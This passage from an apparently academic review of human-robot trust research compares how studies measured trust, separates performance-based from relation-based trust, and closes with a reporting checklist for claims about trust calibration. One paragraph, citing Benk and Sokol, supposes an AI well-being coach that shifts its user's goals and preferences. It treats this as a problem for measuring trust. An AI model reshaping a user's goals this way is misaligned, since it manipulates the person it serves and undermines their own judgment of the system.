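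Another transparency study shows why behavioural data alone would not have been enough. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people steer a robot arm with a joystick while the arm guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. Showing or announcing the guess made it more accurate and more stable. But trust increased significantly with only one of the four kinds of feedback, a box drawn around the guessed object, and only in the more cluttered of two tasks, where it rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

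The person and the arm settled on the same object sooner, which supports a claim about coordination but doesn't show that people knew how often the arm guessed right. The feedback also improved the guesses, so more trust may have been appropriate. Belsare and colleagues recorded how much of the time each guess was right, so they would only have needed to ask participants to estimate that share.

### When reliability is the wrong standard

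Before choosing a measure of capability, the researcher has to know what people are trusting the robot to do. Law and Scheutz distinguish performance-based trust, in a robot's competence at a task, from relation-based trust, in a robot as a social agent that is sincere and ethical. They checked whether each study with a behavioural measure used the same kind of trust in its definition, its question and its measure. Studies of performance were mostly consistent, but studies of social factors often were not:

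- Ghazali and colleagues described trust as what people need to feel safe relying on a robot for physical or emotional support. They measured whether people took its advice on what to put in a drink for an alien.
- Herse and colleagues asked whether people trust a robot more if it considers their preferences, but defined trust in terms of performance and reliability. They measured whether people accepted its restaurant recommendation.
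- Sanders and colleagues asked how trust depends on whether a worker is a human or a robot. They measured which one people would hire for a job, which mostly reflects expected performance.

Law and Scheutz suggest stating who trusts which robot to do what, in which context and when. "Nurses trust the robot" omits the task, context and time. "The night nurses trust this robot to bring the right medicine to this ward" includes a task that a researcher can test.

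The same approach shows which standard fits relation-based trust.

| What people trust the robot to do | What the researcher has to check |
|---|---|
| Carry a glass safely | How often it succeeds |
| Report honestly on its work | How often its reports match what it did |
| Keep a secret | Who receives the information |
| Put the user's interests first | What it does when the user's interests conflict with its owner's |

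Only one of the 33 papers used a purely relation-based behavioural measure. Behrens and colleagues asked people to tell a robot an embarrassing story and give it their login details for a website, and took the amount they disclosed as a sign of trust. A robot that never drops a glass might still share those details with others, so its success rate at carrying glasses can't show whether people trusted it too much when they disclosed them.

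*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) reported average trust of 4.46 and 4.81 in the two conditions that gave users control over their personal data, and 3.96 and 4.10 in the two that did not. Whether the higher trust is warranted depends on whether the controls work and where the data go, not on how good the coaching is.

Separate subscales help researchers compare each kind of trust with its own standard. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), in which a family healthcare robot contradicts a person's memory, reports reliability and competence separately from moral trust. Neither the robot's transparency nor its sociability significantly changed any of the five subscales. People who followed the robot did not trust it significantly more than those who believed the human memory. To judge whether either group was well calibrated, a researcher would also need to know how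 often the robot's records are right when they conflict with someone's memory.

Benk and Sokol point out that an AI system may change its user's goals and preferences, and with them the standard for judging the system. For example, an AI well-being coach might persuade someone to care less about work and more about sleep, and may then look successful by the new goal but unsuccessful by the old one. Without a fixed standard, the researcher can report trust and describe how the person's goals changed, but should not call the trust calibrated or miscalibrated.

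### A reporting checklist

A paper that makes a claim about trust calibration should report:

- the exact claim, including who trusts which robot to do what, and under what conditions;
- the wording of every trust question, including any changes to a published scale, and when people answered it;
- how often the robot succeeded at the same task, over how many attempts, and what counted as success;
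- how many successes and failures each person saw, in what order, and how serious the failures were;
- what people could do instead of relying on the robot, how much effort that took, and what they stood to lose;
- over-reliance and under-reliance rates separately, with the number of trials behind each, and how the researchers handled attempts that people stopped;
- the team's results alongside those of the person alone and the robot alone, if the claim is about the value of working together;
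- how many people dropped out of each group, and at what stage;
- the delay before any repeated measurement, and whether the robot's software or capability changed in the meantime.
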